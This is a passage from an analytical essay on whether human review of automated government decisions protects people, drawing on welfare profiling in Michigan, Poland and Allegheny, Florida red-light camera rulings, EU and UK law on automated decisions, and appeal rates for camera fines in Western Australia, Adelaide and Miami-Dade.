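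MiDAS itself stayed in use much longer. The agency chose Deloitte to build a replacement (*Unemployment agency chooses Deloitte to replace UIA's aging computer system*, 2022). MICPA's *Michigan UIA Plans MiUI Phase Two Launch for Nov. 9* (2026) gave November 9 as the date for moving benefit claims to the new platform, and CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system* reported that it launched after a week-long shutdown.

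Australia's Robodebt scheme removed a human check and used averaged income to calculate welfare debts. The welfare agency had long compared tax records with the income recipients declared. According to the Royal Commission into the scheme, staff used to look into discrepancies themselves and could obtain payroll records from employers. From 2015 the agency shifted that work to recipients, who had to explain differences that were sometimes several years old. If they didn't, the agency could calculate a debt by spreading their annual income evenly across the year. The government stopped relying on averaged income alone in November 2019 and promised refunds in 2020.

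### When software sets the questions or chooses the case

From 2014 to 2019, staff at Polish job centres interviewed the unemployed person in every case, but a computer supplied the questions and the permitted answers. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, notes that the question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 fixed answers. According to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights, the software scored each piece of information from 0 to 8 and used the total to place the person in one of three profiles. The profile determined what help the person could apply for.

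About 2% of unemployed people were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be in the third, which reduced their chances of getting help. The score used only the fixed answers the clerk entered, although the clerk could learn much more in an interview.

AlgorithmWatch cites a government evaluation in which 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. With distrust this widespread, automation bias is an unlikely explanation for any mistakes staff let through. But clerks who think a tool is useless may also rush through the form.

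*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) argues that earlier research on how welfare staff oversee software concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. Its study of the Polish system identifies four kinds of influence on these staff: policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology. Michigan's logic trees are a clear example of policy influence. The rules already dictated the examiner's answer, so better training in automation bias would have made little difference.

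Polish clerks also faced errors that they could not detect by interviewing people. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the designers had used unreliable data, misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions. A clerk might suspect that the software had misjudged one person, but finding a flaw in the formula required a statistical study of the whole system.

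*Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that profiling deprived unemployed people of a right of appeal. This made the clerk's judgement even more important. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner eventually referred the system to the Constitutional Court. The main objection was that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use. The government then decided to scrap the system.

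In Britain, the Home Office uses software called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to choose which immigration cases its officials consider. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that IPIC applies rules to a large pool of records and recommends the next action an official might consider. The department said this saves staff from searching for cases, so they can spend more time working on them.

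That could improve review if officials use the extra time to study each case. But the software also influences which cases they study. An official can reject a recommendation to act against one migrant without learning whether the tool left out someone in the same position who would have been a better choice. Traffic reviewers have the same limited view when they see only flagged images.

Critics think the tool does more than organise work. In *Automating the hostile environment*, the campaign group Privacy International says it obtained details of the tool after a year of freedom-of-information requests, and describes IPIC as recommending people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. In August 2025 the group filed its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), which also covers a tool for reviewing electronic monitoring.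 According to Computer Weekly, the complaint could lead to a ban on using the algorithms.

The two accounts of IPIC are compatible. A manager may see a recommendation as a way to order the queue, while a busy caseworker reads it as advice about what should happen to the person. A caseworker who examines the case afresh protects that person better than one who looks for reasons to confirm the suggested action.

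### Allegheny: call workers with their own sources

Call workers at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect a social worker should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of another call or to be placed outside the home. The tool uses records including earlier contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. It gives each child a risk score from 1 to 20 and shows call workers the highest score in the case.

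The software labelled an investigation "mandatory" if a child's score for placement outside the home reached 18, but a call worker could still reject it with a supervisor's approval.

The county later found that the tool had miscalculated some scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool could miss part of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault to test human review on real decisions. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones call workers had seen. Most were the same or close, but some differed enough to change whether the tool recommended an investigation.

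| Score shown to the call worker | Share sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All cases labelled mandatory | 66% |
| Cases labelled mandatory by mistake | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 that was too low | Almost 60% |
| Other cases with a score of 11 to 15 | About 30% |

The call workers took some account of the tool. Among cases that the recalculated scores placed in the mandatory group, the share sent for investigation rose from 58% before the tool came into use to 71% afterwards. But the workers still rejected about a third of the cases the tool labelled mandatory, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

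They were especially good at recognising families whose scores were too low. Even when the placement score they saw was more than 12 points below the recalculated one, they were as likely to send a high-risk case for investigation as when the software had labelled it mandatory. Later decisions support their judgement. In the 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a new case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

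They did less well when scores were too high. They were noticeably less likely to investigate families with inflated scores only at the top of the scale, and they still sent 57% of the cases wrongly labelled "mandatory" for investigation. This result is more relevant to traffic enforcement, where reviewers look for offences that the software has wrongly reported.

The recalculated score is also an imperfect standard, because it is still a prediction and a call worker can have good reasons to disagree with it. Some scores changed because the facts of a case developed after the call, for instance when staff identified a different person as the suspected abuser. The original scores may have been reasonable at the time. Because the study looked back at past decisions, it could not test what caused the call workers' success.

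De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several explanations. Call workers heard what the caller said and had direct access to the county's records and time to read them, so they could find the correct history even when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and the researchers could not say whether people hired later would do as well.

The tool gave call workers a score without an explanation. If it had displayed the facts behind the score, they might have spotted the false zeros. But they might also have trusted the summary and stopped reading the original records.

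Call workers may therefore have corrected many errors without noticing them. Someone who has listened to an alarming call and read a long family history has reason to order an investigation whatever the score is. In this kind of review, a person only needs to reach a view from other evidence and be free to act on it, even if they don't detect that the software has failed.

The county has since fixed the database fault.

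### What a traffic reviewer has

Allegheny's call workers had the caller's account, which was not used to calculate the score. A traffic reviewer gets something comparable only when the agency provides evidence beyond the camera's record, such as a photograph of the speed sign. Without it, an officer reviewing a speeding case must rely on a number they cannot check, much as the Michigan examiner had to rely on an averaged wage.

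Time is harder to compare. The Allegheny study says call workers had time to inspect the records but doesn't say how long they took. Portland's police had at most about four minutes, which would be enough to compare a car with its register entry but probably not to investigate whether its plate had been copied.

Traffic reviewers usually have more authority to disagree with the software than Michigan's examiners did. No rule requires them to treat its flag as proof, and the contractors' staff in Queensland and Victoria reject most of the images they see.

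Allegheny's call workers can also disagree fairly easily. They needed a supervisor's approval to reject mandatory cases but still rejected some, so requiring a second signature need not turn review into a formality. It can also protect the public from an official who wants to do a friend a favour. The effect probably depends on whether supervisors treat a rejection as a normal part of the job or as something the worker must justify.

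The gap in experience between traffic reviewers and Allegheny's call workers may widen as civilians replace police. An officer who has enforced traffic law at the roadside has judged offences without a camera, just as the call workers had judged calls without a score. A civilian trained only by the camera supplier may never have done so.

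## What does the law require of the human reviewer?

A civilian trained only by the camera supplier may have full legal authority to approve a fine. Whether the approval is valid depends on what the law counts as a decision. Some laws require only that the right official gave approval, while others also require that the official thought about the case. Michigan's benefit-fraud law and New South Wales's law on garnishee orders both require such thought, although lawyers disagreed about how much the New South Wales law requires.

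The difference matters most for an official who works very fast. Suppose she approves one camera image every five seconds, or 720 an hour. She opens each case herself and can reject it, but almost never does. The laws of Florida, the European Union and Britain would not all treat her approvals the same way.

### Florida's red-light cameras

Florida's Mark Wandall Traffic Safety Act of 2010 allows cities to enforce red lights by camera. Only a traffic infraction enforcement officer, who can be a trained civilian, may issue the citation. But the Act states that it does not prohibit a city's agent from first conducting "a review" of the camera's information. Drivers and cities argued for years about how much of the work this provision let a camera company do.

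Eric Arem received a $158 ticket from the city of Hollywood, according to *Florida Appeals Court Strikes Down Red Light Cameras*, an article on a website that campaigns against traffic cameras. The camera company, American Traffic Solutions (ATS), reviewed the images first and sent the city only those it thought showed a violation. An officer viewed them and clicked "Accept". ATS's system then printed and mailed a notice. If the car's owner did not pay or take another available step, the system produced a citation with the officer's electronic signature and badge number.

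In October 2014 Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal threw out Arem's ticket, reversing its own ruling of six months before. It reasoned that if only officers may issue citations, only officers may determine who faces prosecution. But ATS chose the cases, obtained the owner's details, created the citation and sent it. The officer never saw the finished citation. The court said the officer "merely acquiesces" in the company's decision. In *City of Hollywood vs. Eric Arem* (2015), the Florida Supreme Court refused the city's request to review the ruling.

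Parts of this reasoning do little to protect innocent drivers. An image that ATS held back could not lead to a fine, and who prints the letter does not affect accuracy. It matters much more if officers accept whatever ATS sends, because they will then accept its mistakes too. But the evidence that they did so was thin. In the Florida Second District Court of Appeal's *City of Oldsmar v. Trinh* (2016), the judges doubted that the *Arem* court had established as a fact that officers made no independent check. The *Arem* court seemed to have inferred this largely from the wording of the contract, and apparently no ATS representative had testified about how the system worked.

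The next important case came from the city of Aventura, which used the same company. Luis Torres Jimenez had turned right on red at an intersection where the turn was banned. He didn't deny it, but argued that the city's camera programme was illegal.

ATS sorted about 8,000 images a month in Aventura, passing 5,000 to the police and setting 3,000 aside. Its staff followed written guidelines that the city had adopted, including one to check whether the car's front tyres had reached the painted stop line when the light was red. They sent doubtful cases to the police under the rule "when in doubt, send it out". The sergeant in charge testified that reviewing every image would overwhelm the city. At a minute each, 8,000 images would take about 133 hours a month, which is one full-time job at the 1,600 hours a year assumed earlier. The company's screening would have saved about 50 of those hours.

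Jeanette Castro, the officer who issued Jimenez's ticket, had 13 years' experience in the city's police. In court she watched the video again and explained that the car had turned right when the light had already been red for 5.7 seconds and right turns on red were not allowed. She said that nobody else had made the decision. Her explanation is good evidence that the ticket was right, but weaker evidence of how carefully she had first examined the case, because she was describing what she saw when she rewatched the video in court.

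In the Florida District Court of Appeal's *State Ex Rel. City of Aventura v. Jimenez* (2016), judges of the Third District upheld the programme because it met four conditions:

- The contract, the guidelines and actual practice left the company no real discretion.
- The company passed all close calls to the police.
- A police officer decided whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe that the driver had committed an offence.
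- An identified officer gave the case a "full, professional review" and did not merely acquiesce in the company's view.

For the last condition, the judges relied on Castro's testimony and the approval rate. Aventura's officers approved only 65% to 70% of the images they reviewed, which the judges called "far from a mere rubber stamp". At 5,000 images a month, officers were rejecting at least 1,500.

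As in Seattle, we can't tell from the rejections how many innocent drivers the officers spared. A high approval rate would not have proved that the review was careless either, because careful officers would have approved nearly all the cases if ATS had passed on only obvious violations.

The company's own staff were checked more closely in Oldsmar, according to the Florida Second District Court of Appeal. New ATS employees had a week of training, then eight weeks of one-on-one review of their work. After that, the company audited each employee 30 times a week. These audits tested whether staff followed the city's sorting rules, not whether officers later noticed mistakes. Oldsmar also received the recordings that ATS had set aside, so its officers could check what the company was leaving out.

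In 2018 the Florida Supreme Court upheld Aventura's programme and disapproved *Arem* where it conflicted with that result. Jimenez had argued that "review" meant only checking that the images were complete and usable. The judges disagreed, partly because the word appears in the Act just after a list of two kinds of right turn that must not lead to a citation. They inferred that legislators expected the agent to look at what the driver had done. A company can therefore review images "for any purpose short of making the probable cause determination".

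Jimenez also complained that the screening was unfair because ATS might have set aside images of other drivers who had broken the law. The court compared this to a patrol officer who stops one speeding driver and not another. That comparison addresses the drivers who escape a penalty, but the screening may also influence how the officer views the remaining cases.

In its 2018 ruling, the court required a trained officer to determine whether probable cause exists, but said little about how. It approved the Third District's decision, but its own statement of the law does not repeat the condition of a full, professional review. Justice Canady, joined by two colleagues, would have placed even fewer limits on the process. WGCU News (2018) quotes his view that a city could use a company to screen images in any way it liked, provided that only officers issued the citations.

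### The European Union and the credit score

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. A fine has a legal effect, so a dispute about camera fines would probably centre on the word "solely". The rule would protect very few people if a single click by an official were enough to escape it.

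The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed a similar loophole in a credit case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that scores people on how likely they are to repay. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

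The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. On SCHUFA's interpretation, nobody would have had to explain the score to OQ. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain it because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally would not have known how SCHUFA calculated it.

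A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the score counted as a decision because of that factual finding about the banks. The court did not specify how often a person must follow a machine's output before that output counts as the decision, so applying the ruling to traffic fines requires some guesswork.

In Queensland, for example, a flag alone does not determine who is fined, because the camera company's staff reject nearly all of them. Officials accept most of what the company sends on, but people have already examined those pictures. A speed camera reading that officials always accept is closer to the score in SCHUFA. The official cannot check the reading, just as the bank could not recalculate the score.

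This comparison calls for caution for two reasons. First, SCHUFA was engaged in profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate things like a person's finances, reliability or behaviour. Software that judges whether a driver is holding a phone arguably evaluates behaviour, but a device that measures speed does so less obviously. Second, an official may agree with the machine in nearly every phone case because she looked at the pictures and saw a phone.

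Even a fully automated fine would not necessarily break Article 22, which allows automated decisions that national law authorises, as long as that law protects the people affected. According to the CJEU, they must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their side and challenge the decision. A country could therefore apparently pass a law that lets fines go out without a human check, provided that a person reviews the fine when the driver objects.

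The rule may not apply to every camera fine. The EU has a separate directive for personal data that police and other authorities process to prosecute offences. A parking penalty from a city and a speeding case from the police could therefore fall under different rules.

### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has now replaced its Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, as Leiu explains in *Automated decision-making* (2026). The Act also adds this test to the law on police data. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the amended part of the Data Protection Act, gives the same date for those provisions taking full effect.

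The word "meaningful" makes it harder to pass off a formality as a human decision. The Act does not define the word, but requires organisations to consider, among other things, how far they reached the decision through profiling. This is useful for credit or recruitment decisions, but less so for speeding fines, because the machine has measured a car rather than assessed a person.

Parliament also wrote a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence the result. An official who could have pressed "reject" had that opportunity, even if she never considered it. Parliament used different words for everyone else, so it presumably meant to require more of them than an opportunity to intervene.

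For most decisions, however, failing the test no longer makes the decision unlawful. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the rules, describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* (2026). An organisation that makes a significant decision without meaningful human involvement must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

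Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including health data, and they could apply to seatbelt cameras. Software that checked records of medical exemptions before issuing a fine would be using information about drivers' health. Under the general rules, the agency would then need either the driver's explicit consent or a legal basis that also served a substantial public interest. Under the police rules, it would need explicit consent or a law that required or authorised the decision. An agency that wanted to avoid these requirements would have a strong reason to keep a person meaningfully involved in those cases.

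The police also have an exception that lets them withhold the safeguards where necessary for reasons such as protecting an investigation or a prosecution. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. An ordinary speeding case probably wouldn't need such secrecy, since the driver has to know about the fine to pay it.

*Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), a draft that the ICO published for consultation in March, explains how organisations can work out whether the new rules apply to them. The law firm Wiggin reports in *Automated decision-making* that the ICO proposes to read "decision" broadly, as a "conclusion or outcome". On that reading, a software flag might count as a decision, as the credit score did in the SCHUFA case. But the rules apply only if the decision also has a significant effect, and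 a flag that a reviewer rejects has no such effect on the driver.

The ICO's work on recruitment gives the clearest description of the reviewer's role. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says that human involvement must be "active and genuine". The person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change the outcome. Our fast official meets the conditions on timing and authority. Whether her involvement is active and genuine depends on what she does in those five seconds, and the agency may not know what that is.

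She would not be unusual in leaving the question open. In a draft impact assessment, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The Act allows ministers, with Parliament's approval, to settle some cases by making regulations about what does or does not count as meaningful human involvement. They could, for instance, rule out batch approval of fines.

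### Five seconds for each image

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a case, so the official's speed alone would not prove a breach. The table shows how each rule would probably apply to her. These results are inferences, because none of the courts decided a case like hers.

| Rule | Question about the official | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| *Arem*, Florida, 2014 | Did she merely acquiesce in the company's decision? | Breach, though the ruling is no longer good law where it conflicts with *Jimenez* |
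| Third District, Florida, 2016 | Did she give the case a full, professional review? | Probably a breach |
| Florida Supreme Court, 2018 | Did she, and not the company, determine probable cause? | Open |
| Justice Canady's opinion, 2018 | Was she an officer with power to issue citations? | No breach |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Was the fine based solely on automated processing? | Open, but no breach if national law authorises automated fines with safeguards |
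| Britain's general and police rules | Was her involvement meaningful? | Open; if it was not, the agency must provide the safeguards |
| Britain's intelligence services | Did she have an opportunity to change the result? | Not an automated decision |

A driver who challenged an officer's approval would need to show what the officer could not have done in the time she spent on the case. In Aventura each case came with a 12-second video, so an officer who approved one every five seconds could not have watched the whole clip at normal speed. Watching 5,000 clips once takes nearly 17 hours a month, while spending five seconds on each case takes only about seven.

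She might not have needed the video for every case. For a car that drove straight through the intersection, two photographs could be enough if one showed it behind the line with the light already red and the other showed it beyond the line. Right turns are harder to judge. Where an intersection allows a right turn on red, Florida's Act forbids a citation if the driver turned in a careful and prudent manner, and two photographs may not show whether he did. Five seconds could therefore be enough to examine some images properly but far too little for others, depending on what the officer has to establish.

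The result could also depend on who bears the burden of proof. On the Solicitor General's view of the tick box in New South Wales, it would fall largely on the debtor. If an agency had no record of how its staff reached their decisions, a driver there would have difficulty proving that it had acted unlawfully. Under the GDPR, organisations must be able to demonstrate that they process data lawfully, which would be difficult for an agency without such a record.

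A driver who won would get different remedies in different places. In *Arem* the court dismissed the ticket. The trial judge in Aventura felt bound by that ruling and dismissed Jimenez's ticket too, even though Jimenez admitted the turn, but the Third District reversed the decision. A city that risks losing valid fines has a strong incentive to make its review defensible. In Britain, a finding that nobody was meaningfully involved would give the driver a right to be told, to be heard and to have a person look again. Agencies that already let drivers challenge their fines may provide much of this, so they would lose little by admitting that the first decision was automatic.

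Tests of human involvement do not address hidden errors. In England's motorway cases, even a police officer's fully independent decision would have rested on the wrong speed limit. European law addresses such errors more directly when a country authorises automated decisions, because the CJEU says the safeguards must include technical and organisational measures to minimise errors. An automatic check against the sign records could be one of those measures, and it would protect drivers whether or not an officer looked at their cases.

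## Can a right to appeal make up for weak review?

A hidden error that no automatic check catches usually comes to light only if the driver objects. Governments also cite the right to object when people question their cameras. Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal* that, after Western Australia cancelled about 2,000 seatbelt fines, its road safety minister, Reece Whitby, said anyone who felt wronged would get "a fair crack".

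How much protection this gives depends on two rates:

share of wrongful penalties corrected = share of wrongly fined people who object × share of those who win

Suppose an agency replaced a reviewer who catches 70% of its mistakes with a right to object. To correct as many mistakes, at least 70% of wrongly fined drivers would have to object, even if every one of them won. In Western Australia and in Adelaide, drivers contested only 6% or 7% of all fines. Innocent drivers presumably object more often than guilty ones, but they would have to object at about ten times the overall rate. If 30% of wrongly fined drivers objected and 80% of those won, the agency would correct only 24% of its mistakes.

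### Why an innocent driver might pay

Consider a fine of 100 that falls to 50 if the driver pays early. Contesting it takes time worth 20 and forfeits the discount. A driver who pays at once loses 50. One who contests loses 20 whatever happens and another 100 if she fails:

expected cost of contesting = 20 + 100 × (1 − chance of winning)

With an even chance of winning, the expected cost is 70, so she would do better to pay. The two choices cost the same when her chance is 70%, and contesting pays only if it is higher. For other fines, the chance she needs is:

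chance needed = (discount lost + cost of time) ÷ amount payable after losing

The table applies this to the same fine under different rules.

| Rules | Cost of time | Chance of winning needed |
|---|---|---|
| Objectors lose the discount | 20 | 70% |
| Objectors lose the discount, but objecting is quicker | 5 | 55% |
| Objectors keep the discount | 20 | 40% |
| No discount for anyone | 20 | 20% |
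| Objectors lose the discount, and objecting takes much longer | 60 | Contesting never pays |

In the last row, even a driver who was certain to win would spend more on contesting than on paying early.

The calculation leaves out many of the reasons drivers appeal or pay. Because a fine can also carry demerit points, a driver close to losing his licence may appeal even if the odds are poor. Another may pay despite good odds, either to stop worrying about the fine or because he has never been in a courtroom and doesn't want to go to one.

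The chance in the formula is also the driver's chance of proving innocence, which can be much lower than their confidence that they are innocent. Evidence can be lost before a notice arrives by post. Adelaide's council uses a camera car to detect parking offences, and its notices can take up to two weeks to arrive, according to techAU's *SA wants tickets on windscreens, not AI parking fines in the mail* (2026). By then the driver may not remember where the car was parked, let alone have a photograph of it. In November 2026 South Australia's premier proposed making councils leave a notice on the vehicle or hand it to the driver, with limited exceptions.

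It is even harder for people to prove that they were somewhere else. In *Guilty Until Proven Innocent*, Nott describes a Florida man who reportedly received a citation for riding a scooter past a stopped school bus. He did not own the scooter and had not been in the area, and the number plate was unclear in the picture. The authorities cancelled the citation after news coverage.

### Western Australia's seatbelt fines

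Western Australia's new cameras look down into cars and detect phone use and incorrectly worn seatbelts. At least two people independently review each image that the software flags, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. Drivers are also responsible for their passengers' seatbelts.

In April 2026 the press reported that 60% of drivers who challenged a seatbelt fine in Western Australia had succeeded. WhichCar's *Majority of AI Seatbelt Fines Overturned in Western Australia When Drivers Challenge* (2026) gives the underlying numbers and credits them to The West Australian. Although newspapers called the challenges appeals, the state's transport department decided them, so they were internal reviews. The table compares these numbers with techAU's figures for Adelaide's camera car.

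| | Western Australia, seatbelts, 8 October 2025 to 17 April 2026 | Adelaide, parking, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Fines issued | 53,890 | 31,373 |
| Reviews requested | 3,381 | 2,199 |
| Share of fines contested | 6.3% | 7.0% |
| Fines cancelled | 2,043 | 563 |
| Cancelled, as a share of those contested | 60% | 26% |
| Cancelled, as a share of all fines | 3.8% | 1.8% |

The 60% is not an error rate for all the fines, because drivers chose whether to ask for a review. Someone whose photograph shows a fastened belt is much more likely to ask than someone who wasn't wearing one.

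A fine can be cancelled even when the driver was at fault, so the cancellation rate is not an error rate even for contested fines. Whitby said the state had waived fines for people caught "in quick succession" (Ho, 2026, *'Outrageous Mess'*). A driver whose passenger wore the seatbelt under his arm on three successive mornings could get three fines before the first letter arrived. If the department then waived the second and third, it would record two cancellations, although all three photographs showed an offence.

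Whitby used the smaller figure, saying that the vast majority of the fines were accurate because the state had withdrawn less than 4% of them. He was counting every uncontested fine as correct. Drivers did not contest 50,509 of the fines, and if 4% of those were wrong, the state left about as many wrong fines in place as it withdrew.

The department went further and said that 99% of its infringements were correct, according to WAtoday's *More AI Cameras on the Way as 53,000 Drivers Fined* (2026). If that rate held for the seatbelt fines, at most about 540 were mistakes, and at least 1,500 of the 2,043 cancellations, or roughly three-quarters, were made for some other reason, such as leniency towards repeat fines. This is possible, but a breakdown of the cancellations by reason would be better evidence than the department's claim.

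Adelaide's figures have the same weakness. Head Topics' *Adelaide Council Parking Fines Withdrawn At High Rate Amid Oversight Concerns* reports that the council cancelled some fines because drivers had stopped to read an ambiguous sign or had a medical emergency. Raffaele Ciriello, who lectures in information systems at the University of Sydney, thought the high rate of withdrawals probably reflected poor human oversight. He may be right, but the figures he discussed also included fines from inspectors on foot. The council replied that it had withdrawn less than 1% of the camera car's notices from July to September 2026 after a review. That low rate could reflect better decisions or fewer objections, and some drivers may not have objected yet.

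Money alone doesn't explain why so few people in Western Australia objected. A seatbelt fine there is A$550, and a government spokesman told the Albany Advertiser, in *Drivers lose licences after AI road safety cameras detect passengers, children committing*, that reviews were free. If losing a review adds nothing to the fine, a driver who would spend A$50 worth of time on it needs only about a 9% chance of winning to make it worthwhile. Most of those who paid probably believed they were guilty. Others may not have known how often reviews succeeded, since those figures came out only after the cameras had been issuing fines for six months.

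Some drivers also waited a long time for an answer. Citing Perth newspapers, Lam Giang (2026) reports in *Hàng nghìn tài xế bị camera AI phạt oan* that a disability support worker got three of her four fines cancelled after they had put her licence at risk. She had been told to expect a six-week wait, but it took more than two months.

Milly Bartlett was still waiting after three weeks when she spoke to ABC News (McArthur, 2026, *Man wins seatbelt fine court battle as AI traffic cameras face scrutiny*). She said her belt was visible in the photograph, but strong sunlight had made it look white against her top. If she is right, two reviewers missed a visible error. Bartlett had driven for 30 years without a demerit point, and she faced eight because the alleged offence fell in a holiday period with double penalties.

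The department says an official looks at the image again when a driver asks for a review. That official knows that colleagues have already seen an offence in it, and the inspection experiments suggest that this could make the second look less careful. But the cancellations show that officials often reversed the original decision, whether because the driver had told them something new or because they were more lenient than the first reviewers.

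### What the driver believed

Later in 2026, more than 81,000 seatbelt fines had gone out and drivers had overturned about 5,700 of them, or 7%, according to WhichCar. Publicity about the earlier successes may have encouraged more people to object. The police were also dropping hundreds of disputed cases because they struggled to prove that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted. Col Blanch, the police commissioner, said prosecutors dropped cases when drivers offered "reasonable defences", but warned people not to invent stories.

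A court in Queensland had accepted a defence of this kind in January. Hugo Burton, a 22-year-old software engineer, received a fine after his passenger moved his own seatbelt under his arm during a trip. Burton represented himself and argued that it would have been unsafe to keep checking the passenger's belt while driving on a motorway. The magistrate, Kerry Magee, agreed and found that the prosecution had not ruled out the possibility that he "honestly and reasonably believed" that the belt was properly adjusted.

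A photograph taken from above the road cannot show what the driver believed, so this was a hidden error. Better review of the image before the penalty was issued would not have helped Burton, but a right to object lets drivers in cases like his explain what they believed.

The agency could still apply what it learns from one objection to later reviews. Magee remarked that the prosecution would "have some difficulty" with any case where the passenger's belt stayed fastened. A reviewer can often see whether a belt is fastened, so Queensland could tell its staff to set those cases aside or send a warning. The remark need not decide the next case, but it is a reason for the state to reconsider its instructions before hundreds of other drivers have to make the same argument.

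Burton asked the magistrate what would stop the same thing from happening to him again. She told him she couldn't give legal advice. He said the prospect of another court case made him reluctant to carry passengers at all.

Avinash Singh, a traffic lawyer, told ABC News that many legitimate requests for internal review failed and that drivers had to go before a magistrate to get a fair hearing. He probably sees a skewed sample, because a driver who succeeds at the first stage doesn't need a lawyer. Western Australia's figures suggest that internal review can be generous, at least under public pressure.

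### Miami-Dade: a right without a hearing

Drivers in Miami-Dade County, Florida, had a right to contest their fines but for months could not get a hearing. In May 2024 the school district and the company BusPatrol began using cameras on school buses to catch drivers who passed while a bus had its stop sign extended. Sheriff's deputies were supposed to watch each video before the company sent a $225 notice. They had approved 120,000 notices by 19 December, according to *‘Stealing from us’*, an investigation by the Miami Herald and The Tributary, a non-profit newsroom.

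The sheriff's office said the deputies had rejected 27,440 cases, nearly a fifth of the total if both figures cover the same period. But the deputies missed some plain mistakes. Florida allows drivers to pass a stopped school bus on the other side of a raised median, and the newspaper found three drivers who had been fined for doing that. At least 16 others who contacted the reporters complained of the same mistake. The median was visible in the picture on one driver's notice. These drivers came forward themselves, so their cases do not show how common the error was.

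One of them, Robert Strongarone, received his notice in September and filled in the form at the bottom. When he got no reply, he telephoned and spent hours on hold. In January he reached someone at BusPatrol, who knew nothing about how to get a hearing in Miami-Dade.

No hearings had taken place, and at the end of January 2025 only five objections had reached the courts, although some drivers had asked for a hearing early the previous summer. Nearly 1,000 more arrived two days after the reporters asked the sheriff's office about the delay. The office blamed technical problems with the court clerk's filing system. The school district referred unhappy drivers to the sheriff, whose contact details were not on the notice.

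BusPatrol received 70% of the revenue, so it had little financial reason to make objecting easier. People who called its headquarters reached a recorded menu that explained how to pay. The programme brought in $19.5 million in its first six months, equivalent to about 87,000 fines. Jennifer Gonzalez, another of the drivers who had legally passed on the far side of a median, suspected that many people had paid because it was so hard to get a decision. Under the earlier formula, paying would be sensible even for a driver with excellent evidence if nobody would hear the case.

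Paying did not always end the matter either. The fine for a citation filed in court was $344, so when people paid the $225 on their notices, the system showed they still owed $119. The state was then told to suspend their licences, the Miami Herald reported, citing Juan Fernandez-Barquin, the clerk of the court. He also said some tickets had the wrong numbers, so his staff could not find them when drivers came in to contest them.

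The sheriff, Rosie Cordero-Stutz, suspended enforcement in April 2025. That spring a judge dismissed 5,400 contested cases because of the faulty paperwork, but nobody told the drivers, according to the Miami Herald's *Audit*. BusPatrol told the school district's auditors that it had been waiting for instructions from the public bodies. Nobody decided whether these drivers had passed a bus illegally, so the dismissals are almost no evidence of how accurate the deputies' reviews had been.

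More than 40,000 uncontested notices never became court citations, which left their legal status uncertain. A year after the suspension, Cordero-Stutz announced in a statement from Miami-Dade County Public Schools and BusPatrol (2026) that all outstanding citations from the affected period had been dismissed. The dismissal helped people who had not paid but did nothing for an innocent driver who had paid $225 on time.

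The programme resumed in May 2026 with hearings outside the ordinary courts. An early version of the legislation would have had these conducted by a lawyer appointed by the school district, which received part of the fine revenue. The state's Division of Administrative Hearings now conducts them, by video or in person, which gives drivers a more independent decision. Drivers have 60 days to pay, ask for a hearing or name another driver, according to CBS News' *Controversial Miami-Dade school bus camera ticketing program returns with new safeguards*.

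Deputies now check each video against a questionnaire, according to the Miami Herald's *Miami-Dade Public Schools relaunching controversial bus camera program*. A question about a raised median could prevent the best-known mistake before a driver has to object. BusPatrol now charges a monthly fee for each bus and receives $65 from each $225 ticket, so it still earns more when deputies approve more tickets.

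The relaunched programme had issued more than 27,000 citations by early October, according to Hits 97.3's *More Than 27,000 Miami-Dade Drivers Have Been Caught Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). If 5% of those drivers asked for a hearing, the state would have to hold about 1,350 hearings, which would take nearly 340 hours at 15 minutes each. That is manageable if the state has assigned enough staff. Lawsuits have been less promising. In August, LaGrone (2026) reported in *Lawsuits over school bus and school speed zone camera tickets face setbacks* that Florida drivers who sued over bus and school-zone cameras had met dismissals and delays.

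### Drivers who have already paid

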